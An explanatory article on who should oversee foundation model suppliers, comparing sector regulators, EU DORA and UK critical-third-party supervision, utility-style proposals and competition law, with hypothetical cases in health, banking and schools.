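# Oversight of foundation model markets beyond sector regulators

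## What foundation models are, and why their markets raise a question of oversight

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that many others can adapt to their own uses. Examples include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and models that generate images or handle several kinds of data at once. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, supply the most capable ones, and firms in many industries build products on them. Medicine, banking and education have their own regulators, but the model suppliers mostly do not. Economists, lawyers and governments disagree about whether the suppliers need a regulator and, if so, what kind.

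### From training run to product

Developers make a model in stages. In pre-training, engineers cut an enormous body of text or images into small units (tokens), and the model learns how likely each token is to appear with the others. It stores what it learns in its parameters, numbers that training adjusts repeatedly. The UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reported in *AI Foundation Models* (2023) that this work involves hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of data and hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for days. Meta trained one of its 2023 models on 2,048 chips for three weeks.

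The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and avoid harmful output, and customers use it to specialise a model for their trade. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, give the example of a healthcare provider that fine-tunes OpenAI's GPT-4 on its own treatment records. The customer usually supplies the data, while the model's provider often sells the fine-tuning as a service, an arrangement that Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) study in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*. Both companies therefore shape how the finished product behaves, but only the model's provider knows how the underlying model was made.

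Most business customers use a model that stays on the provider's servers. They reach it through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets their software send requests and receive answers, and they pay by the amount of text they process. According to the CMA, these customers usually do not see the model's code, training data or parameters. Some providers let customers run the model on their own machines instead. Others publish the parameters for anyone to download, subject to a licence.

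Cloud companies, which rent out data centres, often stand between provider and customer, sometimes in long chains. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. In their records, OpenAI serves its models through Google's cloud, the Chinese company ByteDance gets access to them through a licence from Microsoft's cloud, and IBM rents them when a client's application needs a larger model. A bank that hires IBM may therefore depend on OpenAI without having a contract with it. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-connected of the roughly 9,700 organisations in the network. This ranking calls for some caution because the researchers started from 36 model providers and the data are densest around them.

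No one controls the whole chain, and knowledge is spread unevenly along it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes deployers, the organisations that put a model to work, as often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet deployers customise the model for the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they want from the product but may not know about faults that someone earlier in the chain has already found.

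### One model in a hospital, a bank and a school

Suppose a provider sells access to one model through a cloud service. A medical software company fine-tunes it to draft reports on chest X-rays, a bank uses it to sort loan applications, and a school district buys a tutoring program that runs on it.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the hospital tool if it counts as a medical device. The agency published a discussion paper on such tools in August 2026. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily lodge a file about the model with the agency, which device makers could then cite with the developer's permission. The FDA also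 asked how a manufacturer should notice and respond when the supplier changes the model. It suggested contracts and technical controls, which leave a device maker to bargain with a supplier that may be far larger. An FDA advisory committee had already pointed out that manufacturers may struggle to report information such as error rates when the model belongs to another company.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is for discussion only and does not address whether its ideas fall within the agency's existing legal powers, according to the agency's page for the paper. In September 2026 the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Much hospital software never goes through FDA review because companies keep to administrative tasks that do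 not trigger device rules. Federal law also excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions, an exclusion discussed in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The bank answers to its financial supervisors. US law forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and Vipra and Korinek argue that the same rules must apply whether a person or a machine makes the credit decision. A supervisor who finds a pattern of biased refusals can penalise the bank and make it change its lending. Any pressure on the model's developer then ordinarily has to come from the bank.

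In schools, the relevant rules cover student privacy, discrimination and teaching standards. American schools that take federal money must follow a federal privacy law, while states and local boards decide what pupils learn. These duties fall mainly on the school and, in some states, on the company that sells it the program. Vipra and Korinek want these standards to apply explicitly to classroom AI, and they expect some of the rules will need rewriting first.

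If the provider releases an update that handles one dialect of English worse than the old version did, all three products may change in the same week. The FDA might eventually see a faulty device, the bank's supervisor an odd lending pattern, and the school board a run of complaints from parents, but none of them has an obvious way to learn that the cause is the same.

### Four terms from economics

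Whether such a supplier needs oversight depends partly on the market it sells in. *Concentration* means that a few firms hold most of a market. The term does not imply anything about how the market became concentrated or whether that does harm.

A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Water supply is the usual example, because the pipes cost a great deal, each extra litre costs very little, and a second set of pipes under the same street would be a waste. Vipra and Korinek find a similar pattern in the most capable foundation models. The provider pays for chips, data and staff before the first sale, pays something more for each fine-tuned version, and then pays little for each answer. The claim that each answer costs little is the weakest part of the comparison. Vipra and Korinek concede that running costs are hard to analyse, and the CMA heard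 from companies that answering requests at scale can take a great deal of computing power. Higher running costs reduce the advantage of having only one supplier.

A market is *contestable* when new firms can enter it easily enough to restrain the firms already there. Even a monopolist in such a market has reason to keep prices down, since a steep rise would attract a challenger. Vipra and Korinek think regulators should care more about contestability than about the number of competitors.

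*Vertical integration* is one company's control of several stages of supply. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud, trains models and puts them into its search engine and office software. Integration can save money, but it can also give a provider a reason to disadvantage its own customers. For example, a company that supplies makers of hospital tools and then launches its own hospital tool could gain by giving those rivals worse terms or no access. Companies can also link the stages through contracts, without common ownership, and those contracts can become less restrictive. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in 2023, whereas the records that Cen and colleagues collected show OpenAI's models on Google's cloud as well.

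### What each kind of law can order

Four bodies of law could apply to a model supplier, and they give an authority quite different powers.

| Kind of law | When the authority can act | What it can order a company to do |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | When companies merge, collude or abuse a dominant position | Abandon a merger, end an exclusive contract, pay a fine or, in the extreme, split into separate companies |
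| Sector regulation | When a product or firm enters the regulated field, and for as long as it stays there | Seek approval before sale, withdraw an unsafe device, change how it lends |
| Utility-style regulation | At any time, whether or not the company has done wrong | Keep prices within a limit, meet quality standards, serve all customers on equal terms |
| Safety regulation | Before and after a model's release | Test the model, report serious incidents, correct or hold back a dangerous model |

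The middle column explains much of the disagreement over who should oversee the suppliers. US competition law does not prohibit high prices in themselves, so the authority has to show that the company did something improper to win or protect its position. Vipra and Korinek point out that this is hard to show for predatory pricing, where a company sells below cost to drive out rivals. A utility regulator, by contrast, can set prices directly. Competition agencies often enforce consumer protection law too, which lets them stop misleading claims and unfair terms in any industry.

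In practice the categories overlap. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in online search, which lets the authority consider special rules for the company before it has broken any. Safety regulation is more distinct, because it can protect people who never bought the product. The EU's AI Act contains rules of this sort. It distinguishes providers of general-purpose models from the companies that build systems on them and the organisations that use those systems (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These parties still depend on one another, since a company that builds on someone else's model relies on that supplier's assurances about how the model behaves.

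### The argument for wider oversight

The case for oversight beyond the sector regulators joins a point about law to a point about markets. It has five premises:

1. Sector regulators govern uses of a model, such as the device, the loan or the lesson.
2. Many uses share a few suppliers.
3. Competition normally disciplines a supplier's price and quality, because unhappy customers can leave.
4. Concentration weakens that discipline, because unhappy customers have few other places to go.
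5. No sector regulator has authority over the supplier.

If all of this is true, a defect or unfair contract term at one supplier can spread through many industries without the market or any sector regulator correcting it at the source.

The legal argument for wider oversight appears in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's February 2024 response to a consultation. Ministers at the time still preferred to regulate most AI by its use, reasoning that risk depends on where and how people use a system. But they conceded that highly capable general-purpose systems fit no single regulator's remit and that many regulators can struggle to enforce rules against the companies that develop them. They gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool. The tool discriminates because a foreign company trained the underlying model on biased employment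 data. The law commonly makes the last company in the chain liable, in this case the accountancy firm, which had the least chance of spotting the problem. Vipra and Korinek make an economic argument that where concentration weakens market discipline, regulators have to secure the quality that competition would otherwise have secured.

Each premise is disputed. Sector regulators do not govern every use. MedTech Dive notes that general chatbots fall outside the FDA's purview even when people ask them for medical advice, so part of the gap may lie in sector regulation itself. The premise that many uses share a few suppliers is more plausible for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, than for other models. Vipra and Korinek themselves expect intense competition among those other models, and companies can download open ones.

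Some doubt that competition protects anyone except buyers. A school can compare prices, but it cannot easily test for hidden bias, and it has little commercial reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers. If so, the public would be exposed even in a market with twenty suppliers, and the case for safety regulation would not depend on whether the market is concentrated. Others trust competition and doubt that concentration has weakened it much, since a handful of rich companies can compete hard for customers and the threat of new entrants can restrain even a single supplier. Vipra and Korinek observe that rivalry may push developers to release models sooner and spend less on safety, so a concentrated market might be safer in some respects.

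The UK government acknowledged that some regulators can already enforce existing law against developers. It cited the CMA's view that competition and consumer law bind developers as well as the firms that deploy their models. The CMA is a cross-sector authority, so its powers are consistent with the premise that sector regulators lack authority over model suppliers, but they make the gap in oversight smaller. Financial regulation challenges the premise more directly, because UK and EU authorities can directly supervise critical third parties, meaning suppliers on which a great many regulated firms depend.

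Five positions have formed around these disputes. Defenders of sector regulation hold that harm arises when models are used, and that existing agencies can deal with it at that point if they have enough staff and information. Others would rely on competition and consumer authorities, whose powers already cover the whole economy, to keep the market open and its sellers honest. Vipra and Korinek would go beyond antitrust and regulate the most capable models like utilities, with rules on price, quality and equal access. Advocates of a public safety regulator want an agency with direct power over developers, chiefly because customers' choices would not prevent some dangers. The fifth proposal is for government to license and supervise private bodies that assess developers' safety practices, instead of doing the assessments itself.

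## The case for leaving oversight with sector regulators

The British and US governments both began by leaving AI to existing regulators, and many companies still prefer that arrangement. Its defenders make four main arguments for dealing with harm at the point of use.

### Why regulate the use and not the model

To illustrate the claim that risk depends on use, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, observed that the same model could be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker and harmless in a video game (remarks reported by MeriTalk in *Obernolte*). A single rule for the model would have to suit both uses. A rule written for the pacemaker would make the game studio pay for safeguards that protect nobody, while a rule written for the game would put patients in danger. A medical regulator can also weigh a device's benefits against its risks. It might accept a scan-reading tool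 that misses a few tumours for a clinic with no radiologist, but refuse the same tool for a hospital that has ten.

The pacemaker example applies better to faults, such as a wrong reading or a biased score, than to dangerous abilities. Frontier models can find weaknesses in software, and Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* warns that malicious use of them can threaten financial firms, their customers and financial stability. A bank faces that danger even if it has never bought a model. Its supervisor can require stronger defences but has no authority over the attacker or the company that trained the model.

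Sector regulators also know their fields. A medicines regulator can judge a clinical trial, and a banking supervisor can judge whether a lender's losses are normal. A new AI agency would have to hire people with this expertise or keep asking the older agencies for advice. However, expertise in banking does not bring expertise in AI. In January 2026, a committee of British MPs found that neither the Bank of England nor the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers, ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests. These tests assess how firms would cope with a shock. The MPs concluded that the regulators and the Treasury were not doing enough, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

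Much of the necessary law already exists, because sector rules, such as the US ban on discriminatory lending, apply to a service regardless of who or what performs it. Defenders of sector regulation value this partly for fairness between AI and human services. If an AI tutor had to meet stricter standards than a human one, families could lose a cheaper service that might be just as good. If it had to meet looser standards, companies could replace teachers just to escape their obligations. Only the authority that sets tutoring standards can hold AI and human tutors to the same ones.

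Applying the same duties to AI and human services may still not protect people equally. Loan officers at forty banks make different mistakes, so one bank may approve an applicant whom another has wrongly refused. If all forty banks use the same model, they may all refuse the same person. A doctor also has to graduate from an approved medical school and pass examinations before treating anyone, so an equal standard for a medical chatbot might mean examining the underlying model before the chatbot advises patients. Equal treatment would therefore tend to require some oversight of the model's supplier.

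The remaining argument is that rules on models could make it harder for new companies to compete with the large developers that the rules were meant to restrain, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small developer as for a large one. If tests and paperwork cost £5 million a year, they take 0.05% of the revenue of a developer that earns £10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns £10 million. But lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small developers. Rules on use also have fixed costs, which fall on hospitals, banks and start-ups that may each have to test the same model separately.

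### The British and American versions

The UK government set out this approach in a March 2023 white paper. The paper gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision. The principles had no statutory force, and ministers created no new regulator to enforce them. In February 2024, the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for applying the principles, in the same response in which it conceded the limits of this approach for general-purpose models.

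The Labour government elected in July 2024 said it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes how politicians were still pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for stricter regulation of American developers in October 2026. Britain has a central body that examines models, the AI Security Institute, set up by the government in 2023, but its early access to models depends on cooperation. Anthropic reportedly did not share the latest version of its powerful Mythos model with the institute. British ministers then had to persuade Washington to drop a policy that required White House approval before the institute could test new American models.

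The financial regulators have mostly given guidance. The industry has generally supported the sector-specific approach and credits it with helping firms adopt AI quickly, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026). MPs on the Treasury Committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules, and rules that hold individual managers accountable, apply to AI. On 2 September the FCA and the Bank of England published detailed material on how firms use frontier models for cyber defence. The material added no rules or expectations.

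A bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives, chaired by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, reported in December 2024. It recommended that Congress keep a sectoral structure, in which agencies use the powers and expertise they already have, and legislate in steps as the technology develops.

Obernolte's plan for sector-led oversight relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Obernolte wants CAISI to build a "regulatory toolbox" of tests and methods for the sector regulators. CAISI might, for example, develop a way to measure how easily misleading input causes a model to make errors. The FDA could then apply it to a diagnostic tool and a banking agency to a loan system, each choosing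 its own pass mark. At a hearing that MeriTalk covered, Obernolte called CAISI's evaluations of AI models essential to this work.

The plan would spare each agency the expense of building its own laboratory. But it would not by itself give a sector regulator a right to information from the developer, and a test result may go out of date when the developer changes the model.

In June 2026 Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office, the bill would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government pay scale allows. CAISI would write voluntary standards and evaluate AI systems. The bill would bar states for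 three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use the models.

In *Free to Build* (2026), the newsletter aicentral argues that American policy was converging in the spring of 2026 on regulating how AI is used. In May, Colorado replaced a broad AI law covering developers and deployers with a narrower one centred on deployers, who from January 2027 will have to disclose their use of AI and let people ask for human review of important decisions. The newsletter concludes that these measures leave the building of AI to the builders. This overstates the case for the Obernolte draft, which would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to adopt and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to CAISI. The following month, Obernolte introduced a bill on advanced models,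 the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte, the most prominent American defender of sector regulation, therefore no longer relies on it alone for frontier models.

The executive branch has gone further. In June President Trump asked developers to voluntarily give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days. By the autumn, according to Bloomberg, the administration was telling OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until American authorities judged them secure.

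### Following the risk to the supplier

A sector regulator can follow risk from the firm it supervises to the company that firm depends on. Financial regulators already do this under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, and under the UK's critical third parties regime. Defenders therefore have a good answer to critics who object that regulating use lets suppliers escape oversight.

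Both systems start with the duties of the financial firm. Under the EU's DORA (text on EUR-Lex), a bank remains fully responsible for complying with the rules when it buys in technology. It has to keep a register of all its technology contracts and show it to its supervisor on request. Before signing a contract, it has to consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on the same company for other important work.

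Stricter rules apply when a service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The contract must then give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must also warn the bank of developments that could materially affect the service, and the bank needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier. A small bank would struggle to negotiate these clauses alone, but the law requires them of every EU bank, so a supplier that wants financial customers has to accept them.

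Direct supervision comes next, and only for suppliers that many firms depend on. In the EU the decision belongs jointly to three authorities, one each for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for financial markets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) contains the numerical tests, and a supplier has to meet all of them:

1. Reach. In at least one category of financial firm, such as banks or insurers, the supplier supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms, and its customers hold 10% or more of the category's assets.
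2. Important customers. The supplier serves at least one bank of global importance, three banks that matter to the wider economy, or one such bank with an especially high score for importance. It also serves at least one systemically important exchange, clearing house or similar body, or three other systemically important firms outside banking.
3. Difficulty of replacement. For 10% or more of the firms in a category, either no other supplier has the capacity to provide the same service or a move would be highly difficult.

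The authorities then assess factors that are harder to measure, including how badly an interruption would hurt the customers and how much those customers depend on one another. The authorities take most of their data from the registers the firms keep. The supplier has six weeks to respond to a proposed designation, and a company that is not on the list can apply to join it.

The test of replacement could keep an AI developer off the list even if many firms use its model. In a hypothetical case, 30 of a country's 200 insurers, holding a quarter of the sector's assets, use one developer's model to decide claims, and the same shares hold across the EU. The developer passes the test of reach, with 15% of firms and 25% of assets. But if 25 of the 30 could easily switch to a rival's model, only 2.5% of insurers would have trouble replacing it, and the developer would fail the test of replacement.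 That result makes sense for a law mainly concerned with keeping services running, but less sense for hidden bias, which can harm claimants at all 30 insurers however easily they could switch.

The British test is looser and contains no percentages. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as Parliament amended it in 2023, the Treasury may designate a supplier if it thinks a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on the service, and how many and what types of firms use it. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains that the Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the Bank, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers), but can act without one. HM Treasury (2024) expected each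 recommendation to take around six months.

### What supervisors can inspect and order

Designation gives the two sets of authorities different powers.

| | EU authorities | UK authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents, incident reports and contracts; summon company representatives | Demand documents; require a report from an outside expert |
| Inspection | Enter and inspect business premises; outside the EU, only if the company consents and the local authority does not object | Open an investigation into a suspected breach; enter premises with a warrant |
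| Changes to the service | Recommend changes, which the company must accept or give reasons for rejecting within 60 days | Make binding rules; order the company to do something or to stop |
| Penalties | Daily payments for withholding information or blocking an inspection; public notice of an inadequate reply to a recommendation | Public censure |
| Last resort | National supervisors order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service | Ban or restrict the supply of services to financial firms |

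The EU can require a company to make daily payments of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. A supplier with €36.5 billion in annual sales takes in €100 million a day, so it would owe at most €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million in all, about half a percent of a year's sales. A company does not owe these payments for rejecting a recommendation, however weak its reasons.

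A ban is the strongest threat in either system, but it becomes harder to use as banks depend more on a supplier. British regulators may impose one only if it will not endanger financial stability. EU supervisors must consider whether a suspension would interrupt the banks' business, and must give the banks time to adjust. The threat may not be credible against a supplier that every bank uses. British regulators can instead order a supplier to correct a problem while the service continues, but if a foreign company ignores the order, they can only censure or ban it.

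Most of the large suppliers are American, which adds a practical difficulty. EU financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the Union only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of designation. That gives the authorities a company to deal with, although the engineers and records may be in the United States. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) raises the concern that control over the cloud providers could remain limited even with some of their European subsidiaries on the list.

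### The suppliers designated so far

No company whose main business is developing AI models was on either list by early December 2026. The EU authorities designated their first 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sorts them into large cloud companies, data centre operators, network and infrastructure companies, and suppliers of specialised financial technology. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, according to a Reuters report of 2 December 2026 carried by CNA (*AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*).

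AI companies may soon come under joint oversight through DORA. Marc Andries, who directs that oversight, told Reuters that they were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future, though he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm to be designated "sooner rather than later". A developer might welcome designation because one set of inspections could reassure many banks.

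The UK took longer to start. Parliament created the regime in 2023 and the regulators' detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had designated no companies. The Treasury Committee urged it to add major AI and cloud suppliers before the end of 2026. In July the Treasury named its first four, which the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists as subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. It designated five more on 17 November, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Besides BlackRock and Bloomberg, the new group includes Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*, so it consists of investment, data and payments companies. The Treasury has acted on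 the committee's request for cloud suppliers but has not designated a specialist AI developer.

Google and Microsoft are both cloud companies and AI developers. If a bank gets a Google model through Google Cloud, supervisors may be able to examine that service as part of their oversight of the cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar models but have no such supervisor. Supervisors could scrutinize them indirectly when banks use their models through a designated cloud provider, because DORA counts dependence through subcontractors and lets the authorities ask a designated company about its own suppliers.

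Banks already depend heavily on outside AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that UK financial firms consider highly material to their business (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This shows that outside suppliers are no longer confined to minor tasks, but it does not measure dependence on OpenAI or its rivals, because third-party AI is a wider category than foundation models.

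### What a supervisor can do about a bank's chatbot

A French bank might buy a chatbot from a software company to explain fees and help customers dispute card payments. The software company uses an American developer's model through a cloud service. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the chatbot could start wrongly telling some customers that they are too late to dispute a payment.

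The authorities that supervise the bank can act quickly against the bank itself. They can make it correct the answers, deal with the affected customers and withdraw the chatbot until it works. They can ask for its register of contracts, its assessment of the software company and its plan for switching to another supplier. If the bank has classed the chatbot as part of a critical or important function, they can also use the inspection rights in its contract. The bank makes that classification first, and if it decides the chatbot is not part of such a function, it may have no right to audit the model behind it.

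In a statement on frontier AI issued on 31 July 2026, the EU's financial authorities said they expect financial firms to strengthen their prevention and detection of cyber risks from frontier models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* points out that the statement imposes no new legal obligations on the companies that supply the models. Those companies will notice it mainly through tougher questions and contract terms from their customers.

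Because the developer has not been designated, the bank's supervisor cannot order it to restore the old version, explain how it trained the new one or warn other banks. The supervisor can tell the bank to stop using the model, but the developer would then lose only one customer. Finding the cause could also take time, because the bank's contract is with the software company and the developer is two steps further along the supply chain.

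Designating the developer would help because DORA allows the authorities to make recommendations about updates. They could examine the developer's records and advise it to notify financial customers of each new version and keep the old one running for some months. The developer could refuse if it gave reasons. British regulators could order it to take the same steps.

Neither regime was designed to cover every problem with a model. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits the British regulators' oversight to the resilience of services supplied to UK financial firms. A model can always be available and still treat one group of customers worse than another. A bank using the model would be responsible for that under discrimination and consumer law, whatever the cause.

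### Each sector counts only its own dependence

The numerical tests in DORA cover only financial firms. A developer that supplied 8% of the firms in every financial category would fall below the 10% threshold, even if a third of Europe's hospitals and half its schools also used its model. A payments specialist that supplied 12% of banks and had no customers outside finance could qualify. The financial authorities have no reason to count the hospitals, and the health and education authorities do not have the banks' registers. In November 2026 the European Central Bank recommended that financial institutions map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*, but that map would also cover only finance.

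DORA treats the effects on customers in other sectors as a reason for caution. Before the authorities recommend a change, the supplier can submit evidence of how the change would affect customers outside finance, and the authorities must try to minimise disruption to them. The recommendations go to the supplier and the financial supervisors, and a hospital that uses the same model has no right to see them.

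Defenders of sector oversight can reply that a correction made for banks will often help other customers too, because they all use the same model. This is plausible for a security flaw but less certain for notice periods, access to older versions and support, which a developer can offer to banks alone.

Health and education authorities could also set up their own regimes. A developer might then face a separate inspection team for each sector in each country, with conflicting demands, and the British duty on financial regulators to coordinate would not extend to regulators in other sectors. The EU's general cybersecurity directive already crosses sectors, and DORA's overseers must consult the directive's authorities where necessary, but it covers security, not the quality or fairness of a model's answers. Measuring how far the whole economy depends on one developer would require registers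 from every sector, which no sector regulator has the power to collect.

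## The case for relying on competition and consumer authorities

Competition and consumer authorities can investigate a model developer because it does business, whoever its customers are. These authorities are the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the United States, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in Britain, and the European Commission in the EU. People who want to rely on them think the problems in the young foundation model market are familiar ones, and want governments to enforce the general law before creating a regulator for one technology.

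Suppose a school's tutoring program runs on a foundation model, and the model's developer doubles the price. If the company that makes the program can switch to another model in a week, no regulator needs to work out a fair price. If an exclusive contract prevents the switch, a competition authority can end the contract and leave the price to the market. The authority needs to know much less than a price regulator would, which is an advantage with a product that changes every few months. Consumer law covers some problems that competition doesn't fix, because it applies even in markets with many sellers.

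The old problems include control of infrastructure, vertical integration and high switching costs. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who worries about a dominant cloud company that gives its own AI products better prices or better access to computing power. Supporters of this approach disagree about how much enforcement is needed. According to Bologa, the hawks believe that a hands-off policy let a few companies monopolise key internet markets, while the doves fear that scrutiny would slow AI down.

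### What an authority has to prove

| Tool | What the authority must show | How long it usually takes |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | A deal is likely to reduce competition substantially | EU: 25 working days, then about 90 more for an in-depth review. US: 30 days, then often many months |
| Action against abuse of dominance | A company dominates a defined market and its conduct harms competition | Several years, and longer with appeals |
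| Market study | Nothing | About a year |
| Advance rules for designated platforms | A service is large and has a lasting hold on its market; no wrongdoing | EU: 45 working days if the company exceeds size thresholds, about a year if not. UK: nine months |

The advance rules take effect some time after designation. EU platforms have six months to comply, and the CMA has to write and consult on each British rule separately.

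### Mergers, and deals that stop short of one

Merger control works before any harm occurs, because companies have to report large deals and wait for clearance. The authority therefore has to predict a deal's effects, and the EU courts recently accepted a bold prediction. In 2023 the European Commission stopped the hotel site Booking from buying the flight seller Etraveli. Booking was dominant in hotels but not in flights, and the Commission argued that flight customers would bring more business to its hotel site. On 9 September 2026 the EU's General Court agreed, according to Mondaq's *EU General Court Upholds First-Ever “Ecosystem” Merger Prohibition*. The court held that strengthening a dominant position does not by itself justify a ban, but that where competition is already weak, a deal that entrenches the weakness can be unlawful even if it adds little market share.

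The judgment came three years after the decision, and Booking may appeal. The delay did not harm competition, because the two companies had to stay separate in the meantime.

Many AI deals fall outside merger law because they are not mergers in the legal sense. A cloud company might take a minority stake in a developer, sell it computing power and win the right to resell its models without gaining control. Between December 2023 and March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. It concluded that four of them fell outside British merger law, including Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The CMA took about fifteen months to reach that conclusion on Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since taken control.

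Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a model developer, and licensed its technology. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that this counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. An authority can therefore treat a hiring deal as a merger if the law is flexible enough.

Chip companies use similar arrangements. In December 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to pay $20 billion to license the chip designs of a competitor, Groq, and hired Groq's engineers. In *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, two Democratic senators asked whether the companies had structured the deal to avoid antitrust law. The Justice Department later examined Nvidia's conduct after the deal, so an unusual structure does not prevent an investigation.

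US filing rules also exempt some share purchases, including those made "solely for investment". In March 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on whether to change this exemption and the one for minority stakes. According to National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026), they will decide on next steps at the end of the year. Partnerships are a serious weakness in the case for relying on general authorities, but legislators and agencies could reduce it without creating a new regulator.

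### Cases against dominant companies

The maker of hospital tools in Section 1 might lose access to a model when the model's developer launches a competing tool. To stop this under European competition law, the Commission would first have to show that the developer was dominant. It regards dominance as unlikely below a market share of about 40%, so a developer with 30% could probably cut off the toolmaker lawfully. Even if the developer was dominant, the Commission would generally also have to show that the toolmaker could not do without that model.

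Defenders of competition law think it is right not to intervene when a toolmaker has good alternatives, because that toolmaker needs no help. Their argument is weaker if the toolmaker has spent a year fine-tuning the model and gathering clinical evidence for it, because the law would treat rival models as alternatives even though the toolmaker could not switch to them in time to save its business.

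The most common objection is that these cases come too late. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel in 2009 for paying computer makers to limit sales of products with a competitor's chips, and the General Court was still adjusting the fine in December 2025, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reports that the EU's highest court confirmed a 2018 decision against Google in 2026. These dates somewhat exaggerate the delay, because a company normally has to change its behaviour when the Commission decides, not when the last appeal ends. But the Commission investigated Google for three years before its decision.

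French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. In July 2026, after several more generations of models had appeared, the French competition authority described its investigation as almost complete, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

Authorities can move faster by ordering a company to stop a practice temporarily while they investigate. The European Commission has considered this against Meta, which shut competing chatbots out of WhatsApp. It warned Meta that the ban could keep rivals from entering or growing in the market for AI assistants, and Meta offered to charge them a fee instead of banning them. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said officials were assessing the offer. She also said they were examining the whole AI supply chain, including models, training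 data and cloud services, according to Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech*.

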